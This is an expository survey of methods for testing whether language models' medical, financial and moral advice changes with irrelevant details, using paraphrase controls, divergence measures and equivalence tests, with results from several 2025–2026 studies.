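In May 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed control edits that work much like a placebo. For the main one, they measure what share of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) the targeted edit changed, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original to change about the same share. In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Changing her gender alters one of 58 tokens, so the control also alters one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

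Matching the size of the paraphrase to the size of the edit matters because bigger rewordings cause more flips. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, its flip rate rose from 6% with paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens to 14% with paraphrases that changed 60%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and one that changes much less would make it look too large.

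They also use two simpler comparisons. One adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." The other sends the unedited prompt repeatedly, which measures random variation alone.

The central result comes from 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions in MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, excluding any where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases, and the matched paraphrase changed it in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 14.9% would look like a serious bias.

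The 70-billion-parameter version was steadier, but the gender swap had a slightly larger effect on it than the paraphrase, with flip rates of 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). The paper's best-known comparison therefore holds only for the smaller model. Even for that model the result is not very favorable, because an adviser that changes one diagnosis in seven after a light rewording is over-responding, whether or not gender is involved.

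### Measuring changes that do not flip the answer

The flip rate misses any change in probability that doesn't change the answer, such as the earlier example where the probability of "yes" fell from 95% to 85%.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* registers such a shift. Call the two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*, and their average *M*. The divergence is the mean of two terms, which measure how far *P* and *Q* each lie from *M*:

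JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

The sum is over the possible answers *k*. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. In the example, *M* is 90% yes and 10% no.

KL(*P*‖*M*) = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10) = 0.074 − 0.050 = 0.024

KL(*Q*‖*M*) = 0.85 log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.10) = −0.070 + 0.088 = 0.018

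The mean of the two is about 0.021 bits.

| Probability of "yes" | Does the most likely answer change? | Divergence (bits) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 85% | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 85% → 95% | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 55% → 45% | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The only flip in the table comes from the smallest movement. The first two rows have the same divergence but move in opposite directions, so divergence alone can't show whether an edit made a model more or less favourable to a group of people.

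A *signed regression coefficient* can distinguish a response to the fact from general instability. The researcher codes each edit by direction, for example +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and records how much the log-odds of an answer, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], changed in each pair. Fitting the equation "change = *β* × direction + error" gives *β*, the average shift produced by a swap to female. If the shifts have no consistent direction, *β* will be close to zero even if they are large.

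In simulations by Yang and colleagues, divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. However, calculating divergence requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which some commercial providers do not supply. A tester can estimate them by sending each prompt many times, but this costs more.

### Re-testing a published finding

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, with 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts. Some texts were edited to swap or remove the patient's gender, and others to make the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or "colorful" ("wow", "really"). The models and students judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. Gourabathina and colleagues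 concluded that the gender and style edits influenced the models more than the people.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this study with control edits, using 100 of the cases and two Llama 3.1 models. They ran 120 tests comparing edits with the matched paraphrase, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and both models. Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all involved colorful language and the 8-billion-parameter model. On the question about managing at home, colorful language flipped that model's answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

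With ten samples per prompt, responses changed by more than random variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, however, the edit did not differ significantly from the paraphrase on any measure. Sending the same prompt again is therefore not an adequate control by itself, though part of the gap between the two results may come from differences between the tests.

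The original study also had a problem with its measure, *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer before an edit reduces uncertainty about the answer after it. A model that answers yes for 99 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer scores just 0.08 bits, because there is so little variation to predict. Someone who answers yes for half the patients, then reverses a tenth of the yes answers and a tenth of the no answers, scores 0.53. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so they could have scored below the students on those questions without being any less stable.

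Still, with only 100 cases, the tests could have missed modest effects, so the re-analysis doesn't show that 115 of 120 effects were absent. The paraphrases are also less trustworthy as controls for the style edits, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. One heavy paraphrase of the message about sneezing turned "Should I be worried?!" into a question about whether to be worried "or consider this urgent", which could easily change advice about whether to see a doctor. When a control edit changes the meaning, it causes extra flips and can hide a real effect of the targeted edit, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sensible precaution, described in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), is to use a control edit only after a second model has checked that both versions state the same facts.

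### A bias that survives the comparison

With this method, Yang and colleagues did find a bias where they expected one. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender in a biography changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, a negligible difference in practice. But a regression showed that a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

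Direction may matter just as much for one of their negative results. DiscrimEval is a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. Llama 3.1 70B was more inclined to say yes when the person was Black than when the person was white, by an average of 1.00 in log-odds over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from a matched paraphrase, but those tests compared only the size of the shifts, not their direction. Paraphrases can cause equally large shifts that mostly cancel out when averaged. The average of 1.00 remained after any cancelling, so a test that accounted for direction might well have found an effect.

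### How often a model disagrees with itself

Random variation also limits what a flip rate can show. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had six models work through 16 invented hospital cases up to ten times each, with nothing changed. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, took a different action in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for transfers to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a judgement for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across the six models, overall rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

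They also worked out how a real effect adds to this background. Suppose a model says yes with probability *p* before an edit and *q* after it, and the tester samples one answer to each version. The expected flip rate is the average of the rates at which the model disagrees with itself on each version, plus (*q* − *p*)².

With the earlier figures of 95% and 85%, two answers to the same prompt differ 9.5% of the time before the edit (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 25.5% of the time after it. The average, 17.5%, is the background rate. The effect of the fact adds 0.1², or one percentage point, which brings the flip rate to 18.5%. A ten-point change in the model's probability would be hard to detect from so small an increase, so a flip rate no higher than the background is not evidence that the fact had no effect on the model's answers.

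The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, yes turns to no in 14.25% of pairs and no turns to yes in 4.25%, so 77% of the flips go the same way. If the fact had no effect, the split should be about even. *McNemar's test* checks for this imbalance and needs only one answer per version, provided there are enough cases. It can miss effects that run in opposite directions in different cases and cancel out.

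Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero reduces disagreement among its own answers but does not always eliminate it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no disagreement at this setting in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. For a model they reached through an online service, answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. If users will get answers at a higher temperature, the tester should measure the background rate of disagreement at that temperature.

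### What it takes to show that a fact made no difference

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, reporting such results as "no difference" is a long-recognised mistake that persists. To claim that a fact made no difference, a researcher needs evidence that the test could have detected one.

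A *positive control* is an edit that should certainly change the output. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger. They also ran a negative control, making the patient a year older and asking the same question, which had almost no more effect than a paraphrase. These checks would expose a broken set-up, which is a fairly common problem. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of bias in fact-checking, five of the 11 models tried failed the preliminary checks. But detecting an effect as large as 87% is only weak evidence that a test can detect a small one.

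Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a more demanding control. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. To find out how small a bias they could detect, they planted disparities of known size in the emergency rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Their null results for that task therefore don't rule out disparities of about 0.10 or less.

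An *equivalence test* goes further by checking whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, which gives an upper and a lower limit. One test checks whether the data reject a difference at or above the upper limit, and the other checks whether they reject a difference at or below the lower limit. If both differences are rejected, the researcher can treat the conditions as equivalent for practical purposes. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

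Choosing the margin is a practical judgement. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, where patients report feeling slightly better after a 9 mm improvement. A flip rate two points above the control might be tolerable for restaurant tips but unacceptable for advice about chemotherapy.

Narrow margins need many cases. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes measured on the same cases under two conditions:

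*n* = *d* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/*m*]²

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of cases in which the two conditions give different outcomes. The constants correspond to a 5% error rate for each one-sided test and an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. If *d* is 14%, showing equivalence within two percentage points takes 2,164 cases, and halving the margin to one point quadruples that to about 8,660.

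For the 919 MedQA questions, the reported p-value implies a 90% interval of roughly −1 to +3 percentage points for the difference in flip rate between the gender swap and the paraphrase. The smaller model might therefore respond to gender somewhat more than to rewording. Showing that the two flip rates are within two points of each other would take roughly 2,000 questions, more than twice as many as the study had.

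Vohra and Ravikiran show how to report such limits. They set a margin of 0.067 places in a ranking of four candidates, the largest ranking penalty in an earlier study. Their first sample of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty that large for applicants with Black names, so they collected 12,000 more ranked positions. The combined data ruled out any penalty above 0.052 places. For loans and emergency care, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they drew no conclusion about a 0.067-place penalty in those settings.

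Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial effects become statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, therefore reports the narrowest margin that the data support, so readers can decide whether a difference of that size matters.

### Why sensitivity is not the same as appropriateness

Whether a model should respond to a fact is a separate judgement. The biographies that Yang and colleagues used illustrate this. Most nurses are women, so gender is some evidence about a stranger's profession. A model may reasonably use that evidence to guess what someone does for a living, but not to decide whom to interview for a professorship. The same coefficient could therefore describe sensible inference in the first task and discrimination in the second.

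When a fact matters to the decision, the usual worry is that the model responds to it too little. In the tetanus example, control edits could show that the date of the last dose affects the advice more than rewording does, but only the CDC's rule shows which way the advice should change. A flip rate well above the control rate would still be a poor result if the model gave the wrong advice in half the cases.

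*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) compares cases in which a genetic mutation makes a disease resistant to a drug with matched cases in which the drug should work, so the right answer to each case is known. A model that endorses the drug equally often in both groups fails the test, however consistent its answers are. When the researchers asked each question three times, the overall rate at which models endorsed the drug in resistant cases varied by at most 4.8 percentage points. Yet all three answers agreed in only 75.6% to 88.8% of individual cases, depending on the model. A model can therefore endorse the drug at a steady overall rate and still change its advice for the same patient when asked again.

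## Changing details that should not matter

A test of whether advice stays the same needs a change that gives the model no reason to alter its recommendation. Such changes are harder to find than one might expect. Rewording a probability is a clear example, because a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of not succeeding.

### Equal odds in different words

Zhang and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, on that equivalence. It contains 240 invented decisions, such as whether to enrol in a programme, about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision appears in both wordings, with the chance of a good outcome set at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in turn. The seven models answered yes, no or uncertain at temperature zero.

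The answer differed in 32.4% of comparisons. When the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, 92% of the 2,153 changes were one step against taking the action. Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Random instability would have produced about as many steps in the other direction.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, changed its answer in 63.3% of comparisons. The other six ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33.4% (GPT-5) and averaged about 27%. The wording mattered most when the chance of success was low. On a five-point scale, the models rated an action 0.54 points riskier under the failure wording when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points riskier when it was 80%.

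As a control, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the success and failure versions disagreed 34.3% of the time, so random variation can't be the main cause. Without a matched paraphrase, they couldn't rule out that the models are sensitive to rewording in general, but that explanation is unlikely because the answers shifted mostly in one direction.

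They also tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out the missing probability itself cut the rate only to 22.8%. The first remedy succeeds partly because it removes most of the difference between the prompts, but it is still useful because software could add the missing number before the question reaches the model. Neither remedy necessarily improves the advice, since a model can be consistent and still be wrong, and most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer.

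### Text with no bearing on the decision

An assistant that searches the web reads a lot of material unrelated to the user's decision. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured how such material affects answers by placing a passage before a question and comparing the model's answer with the one it gave without the passage. In one of their 24 workplace choices, an arts centre must decide whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or use it for all eighty. The passage describes industrial workshops where new procedures either developed faults late in a run or kept working.

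Without a passage, the eight models took the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. Reports of failure lowered that rate by 25 percentage points, and reports of success raised it by 25. The three closed models were among the most affected. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time with no passage and less than 1% of the time after a report of failures. Claude Opus 4.7's rate moved by 40 points or more in each direction. Both models ran with reasoning switched off. Turning it on may not reduce the shifts, since they grew when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering.

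These shifts are not clearly errors. News that new procedures often fail late in a run is some evidence, though weak, about a new way of folding cards, and a sensible manager who read it might try ten sets first. A 50-point shift seems excessive for a report about other industries, but the task has no right answer against which to judge the size of the shift.

Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of 24 tasks in which the model has to pick the cheapest product that meets every requirement. In one, the user needs a charger that delivers at least 65 watts and costs no more than A$60. Charger A delivers 65 watts for A$49 and charger B delivers 60 watts for A$44, so A is the only correct choice. The added text consists of reviews about matters such as packaging, labels and customer service. Any shift towards B when the reviews are added is therefore a shift towards a wrong answer.

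In the main comparison, the reviews more than doubled the probability of the wrong product across five open models. The increase was 13.5 points when the wrong product failed a requirement and 8.1 points when it met them all but cost more. Criticism of the wrong product raised its probability almost as much as praise did (17.1 points, compared with 19.2). The models seem to have favoured whichever product they had just read about, at least when it was the wrong one, so filtering out flattering reviews would leave most of the effect.

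The same five models also accepted false claims about wind energy more often after reading passages about unrelated everyday activities. Their acceptance of false claims rose 14 points more than their acceptance of matching true ones. Part of that gap may be a ceiling effect, because the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims.

The evidence of outright errors covers only these open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude only on choices where either option was defensible, so the study doesn't show whether those models would also pick the wrong charger.

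A reminder to evaluate the material critically reduced the effect of failure reports by about 37%, but it also made the models more cautious when they saw no passage. Without a passage, their rate of less cautious choices fell from 43% to 34%, so the effect shrank partly because the baseline was lower. A tester who reported only the smaller effect might wrongly credit the reminder with improving the models' judgement.

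### Language, insurance and housing in triage

Emergency triage staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, and a patient's insurance should not affect that decision. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. Each model rated a case on a five-level scale, then rated it again with one line added, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details.

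The researchers dropped one model because it gave the same rating in all five repeat runs for fewer than 4% of cases. In the other nine, a line about race or language changed between 5% and 72% of ratings. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had given extra training on triage cases, changed the fewest, and a version of MedGemma 27B, a medical model, changed the most. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the nine, changed 53%, so neither size nor medical training reliably prevented these changes.

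The audit has no neutral sentence as a control, but the researchers added both the ordinary and the unusual version of each detail. The results for the ordinary version are a fair substitute. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B without the extra training.

| Line added to the case | Rating changed | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
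| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Commercial insurance | 19.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 19.6% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding a note that the family spoke English changed nearly one in five ratings. Adding a note that the family needed an interpreter changed 25.9%, but much of that effect may come from adding an extra line, regardless of its content.

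The housing results show why the direction of a change matters. The notes about stable housing and homelessness changed almost the same share of ratings, so comparing flip rates alone would have shown almost no difference between them. But when the note about stable housing changed a rating, it nearly always made the case less urgent, while the note about homelessness usually made it more urgent. Rating a homeless child's case too urgent is safer for that child than rating it not urgent enough, but in a crowded department it moves the child ahead of someone equally ill.

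### A friend's reassurance and the form of the answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. It ran on a version of GPT-5-mini at the time. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of transport, and misleading remarks, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

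The misleading remarks had a clear effect only in borderline cases, where the physicians who set the answers had accepted two neighbouring levels. In those cases, the remarks raised the rate of shifted recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240), though 30 of the 32 were still at an acceptable level. In cases that clearly needed urgent or emergency care, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the answer was not urgent enough in 13.4% of versions with a remark and 17.9% of versions without one, which is not a significant difference.

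The results on race are inconclusive. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of Black patients' cases 17.0% of the time and white patients' cases 14.3% of the time, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

Normal test results had a much starker effect. One case described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, but for none of the 16 that also reported normal blood tests, even though normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line. In another case the banner appeared more often when test results were included, so it did not follow a simple rule. The triage advice for the 27-year-old was the same in every version, which suggests that the fault lay in whatever triggered the banner rather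 than in the assessment of urgency.

The study is best known for finding that ChatGPT Health advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about emergencies. The 64 answers come from only four case descriptions covering two conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same four descriptions without misleading remarks or obstacles. They varied how the case was written and how the model had to answer, neither of which should affect the advice.

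| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

The 50% looks worse than it is. In those answers, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no same-day level, so the graders recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Part of the difference between formats therefore comes from the scoring. The experiment can't show how much, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and the advice itself may also have changed.

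Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the reverse in an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 multiple-choice runs, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 runs where it could answer freely. The effect of the format evidently depends on the case. FrameBench-HPS and the passive-exposure study also made models choose from fixed options, so their figures may not apply to ordinary conversation.

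### Asking for a recommendation instead of an analysis

The strength of a correlation as evidence doesn't depend on whether a manager wants to act on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, published in June 2026) tested whether models would point out that a correlation might not be causal. It used six statistics about companies and AI, including one that firms using AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, which could simply reflect the size or industry of the firms that adopt it. Each statistic came with a request for either academic analysis or practical advice on a management decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An answer passed if it named a specific reason why the statistic might not show cause and effect.

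Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers passed, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical ones. But only the academic prompt asked for an analysis "from the perspective of causal relationships", so the gap could reflect that strong hint as well as the purpose of the request. A cleaner test would have left the phrase out of both prompts. The experiment does show that these models can identify the problem when a user points towards it but seldom raise it otherwise. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because the managers who most need the warning are those who don't know to ask about causation.

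The phrasing of the practical request also mattered. Of the 35 practical answers that passed, 34 answered the one request that asked how the company should judge the matter. The other five requests asked for things like a proposal or a way to explain the idea to management, and only one of the 200 answers to them passed. In at least one of these five, the user had already been told to introduce AI across a department. A model could reasonably treat that decision as settled, although a warning about the expected savings would still have been useful.

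Okumura then sent a single follow-up sentence asking the model to reconsider from a causal perspective. The pass rate rose to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to between 93% and 100% for the others, so the models clearly had the relevant knowledge. We don't know whether the same sentence would also make them doubt good evidence, because all six statistics were weak and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Adding a matched case based on a well-run randomised trial would answer this.

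Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura graded 50 of Claude's practical answers without seeing the scores and agreed with 90% of the scores. This is reassuring about the grading of Claude's answers but gives little evidence about the grading of the other models' answers.

### When people disagree about whether a detail matters

Moral advice is especially hard to test this way because people disagree about which details are relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas in which the only way to prevent some harm is to break a rule such as "do not kill". They then edited the dilemmas in one of three ways: spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, so that a gang's hostages became "your family".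 Most of the resulting shifts in the models' judgments were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

The question format explains little of this, because the result for each dilemma averages over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the answers. However, Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they made no morally irrelevant edits for comparison, so some of the movement may be a response to added text of any kind. Added text alone is unlikely to explain all of the movement, because nearly all of the models moved in the same direction.

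Someone who believes that people owe more to their own families will see the shift for relatives as a proper response to a relevant fact, while someone who believes that morality demands impartiality will see it as over-response. How to interpret the other two edits depends on whether the original dilemma already made the harm obvious. If it did, spelling out the harm adds no information, and a change of answer is much like the changes in FrameBench-HPS. If a reader could have missed the harm, the edit supplies a fact that ought to count, and ignoring it would be an error.

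Human answers don't resolve the dispute. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, respondents also moved towards breaking the rule, by 12 points when the victim was someone close, 11 after a vivid description and 8 when the text spelled out the harm. Spelling out the harm had the smallest of these effects on people but the largest on most of the models. A model could be adjusted to answer more like people do, but people are also swayed by whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss, so the model may copy their mistakes too.

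Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions. A model could decline to answer moral dilemmas, apply rules consistently whatever the circumstances, or weigh circumstances much as people do. The third leaves open which people the model should resemble. They also strengthened or weakened the effect in Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting its internal activations, which lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. An organisation might therefore be able to choose how much such details affect a model's answers, but it would first have to decide how much they should. Until then, a tester can report the size and direction of these shifts but has no basis for marking them as failures.

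### Why resistance to irrelevant details is not enough

A model that ignored everything the user added would get a perfect score on most of these tests, so the triage audit included a positive control that added facts that ought to make a case more urgent. When told that the child was having a seizure, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 86% of cases before extra training and in all of them after it. For severe pain, it did so in 64% of cases before and 90% after. Adding a line about race or language changed 19% of ratings before the extra training and 5% after it. The training therefore made the model better at using relevant facts and at disregarding irrelevant ones, although a seizure is hard to overlook and the control provides little evidence about subtler signs.

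The same model can disregard facts that matter and respond to details that don't. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their recommendation in 33% of FrameBench-HPS comparisons, although only the wording had changed. On *MedEinst*, the same two models mostly kept an initially correct diagnosis after the decisive fact had changed. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. An evaluator has to test for both faults, preferably on the same cases.

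## Varying every fact in a client's profile

Investment advice should depend on many facts, such as the client's age, income, debts, attitude to risk and when they will need the money. A model could correctly recommend more stocks to clients who say they will accept more risk, and so pass a test that varies only that fact, while making almost no use of the others. Ross and Lo use the term *heuristic collapse* for when a decision that should depend on many facts depends on a few prominent ones. It differs from prior dominance because the advice does change from client to client. It is hard to spot in a single conversation because a portfolio that fits the client's stated attitude to risk looks reasonable by itself.

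They looked for heuristic collapse with a sensitivity analysis, published in April 2026.

### Inventing 1,000 clients

Even a short profile has too many versions to test them all. Ten of the characteristics that Ross and Lo varied, with the values they used for each, allow about 165 million combinations. They chose 1,000 by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides the range of each characteristic into 1,000 equal slices, one per client, and takes one value from each slice. It then shuffles the values for each characteristic separately and joins them into profiles. The resulting clients cover the full range of every characteristic, and no characteristic predicts another.

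The second property matters because older people usually have more savings. If that were true of the test clients, nobody could tell whether a model was responding to age or to savings. Among these clients, the correlation between any two of age, income, savings, debt and number of dependents was at most 0.07.

Each of the four OpenAI models acted as a financial adviser. It had to divide the client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency, and explain its choice. Each model did this once without tools and once when it had to search the web first.

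### Reducing the portfolios to one number

Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes, such as stocks and bonds. For each class, they fitted a *surrogate model*, a simple statistical model that predicts another model's output from the same inputs. They tried two kinds. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts clients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 50. *Ridge regression* uses a weighted sum of the client's characteristics and penalizes large weights.

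They kept whichever kind of surrogate better predicted the recommendations for clients left out of the fitting. They measured success by R², the proportion of the variation in the recommendations that the surrogate predicts. If R² is low, the surrogate matches the language model poorly, so examining it reveals little about what drove the advice.

Each surrogate yields an importance score for every characteristic. In a forest, the score reflects how much sorting clients by that characteristic narrows the spread of recommendations. In a regression, it is the size of the weight. Dividing each score by the total gives shares, *s*, that add up to 1. The *feature concentration* is the sum of their squares:

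FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. With five inputs of equal importance, each share is 0.2:

FC = 5 × 0.2² = 0.20

If one input has 80% of the importance and the other four have 5% each:

FC = 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65

The index ranges from 1/*k* for *k* inputs to 1, when a single input has all the importance. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest share. In the second example, the four minor inputs together have a fifth of the importance but add only 0.01 to the index.

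### What the portfolios followed

GPT-4o's recommendations for stocks had a feature concentration of 0.78, and the surrogate predicted them well, with an R² of 0.88. The client's self-reported risk tolerance had 88% of the importance, which by itself accounts for nearly all of that concentration score. The GPT-5.4 models depended less on risk tolerance.

| Model | Stocks, no search | Stocks, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
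|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The figures are risk tolerance's share of the importance. Ross and Lo summarise this share as 57–88% across most models, but their detailed results for stocks put two of the four models slightly below that range. Age and the investment timeline were much less important in most models, and income had very little importance. GPT-5.4's advice depended on a wider range of facts. For example, the amount it put into cash depended most on the client's liquid assets, which had only 30% of the importance.

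Web search cut GPT-4o's feature concentration by 65% for cash and 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, but it made GPT-5.4 Mini more dependent on risk tolerance for both stocks and bonds. The paper reports that concentration rose by 16% for GPT-4o's stock recommendations. This looks like a sign error, because the largest feature share fell from 88.2% to 80.8%, which implies that concentration fell by 12 to 16%.

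Lower concentration after a search doesn't necessarily mean the model used the profile better. R² also fell for most product classes. Ross and Lo take this as a sign that the advice drew on more of the client's characteristics, but search results vary from one query to the next. If that variation made the portfolios more erratic, the surrogate would have had a weaker pattern to fit, and the importance scores could have spread out for that reason alone.

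### Different portfolios without individual advice

Ross and Lo also measured how much the portfolios differed between clients. For each pair of clients, they compared the percentages the two held in each product, added up the smaller ones and divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse. The smaller percentages add up to 80 and the larger to 120, so the similarity is 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0.

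GPT-4o's portfolios were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.26, even though it depended most heavily on a single fact. These results are compatible because similarity measures how much the advice varies, not which facts it varies with. For example, an adviser could have just four portfolios, one for each level of risk tolerance, with no products in common. If 250 of the 1,000 clients were at each level, each client would have the same portfolio as 249 others and nothing in common with the remaining 750. The average similarity would be about 0.25, almost the same as GPT-4o's, although the adviser used only one fact. GPT-4o was not that crude, but the example shows why low similarity is poor evidence of personal advice. A model that chose at random between two nearly identical index funds would also look more personal by this measure than one that always chose the same fund.

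The written explanations could mislead in the same way. For 100 clients per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the explanation written after a web search with the one written without a search and were asked, among other things, which was better tailored to the client.

| Model | Similarity, no search | Similarity, with search | Search version better tailored | Other version better tailored |
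|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.26 | 17% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.42 | 87% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 45% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 37% | 3% |

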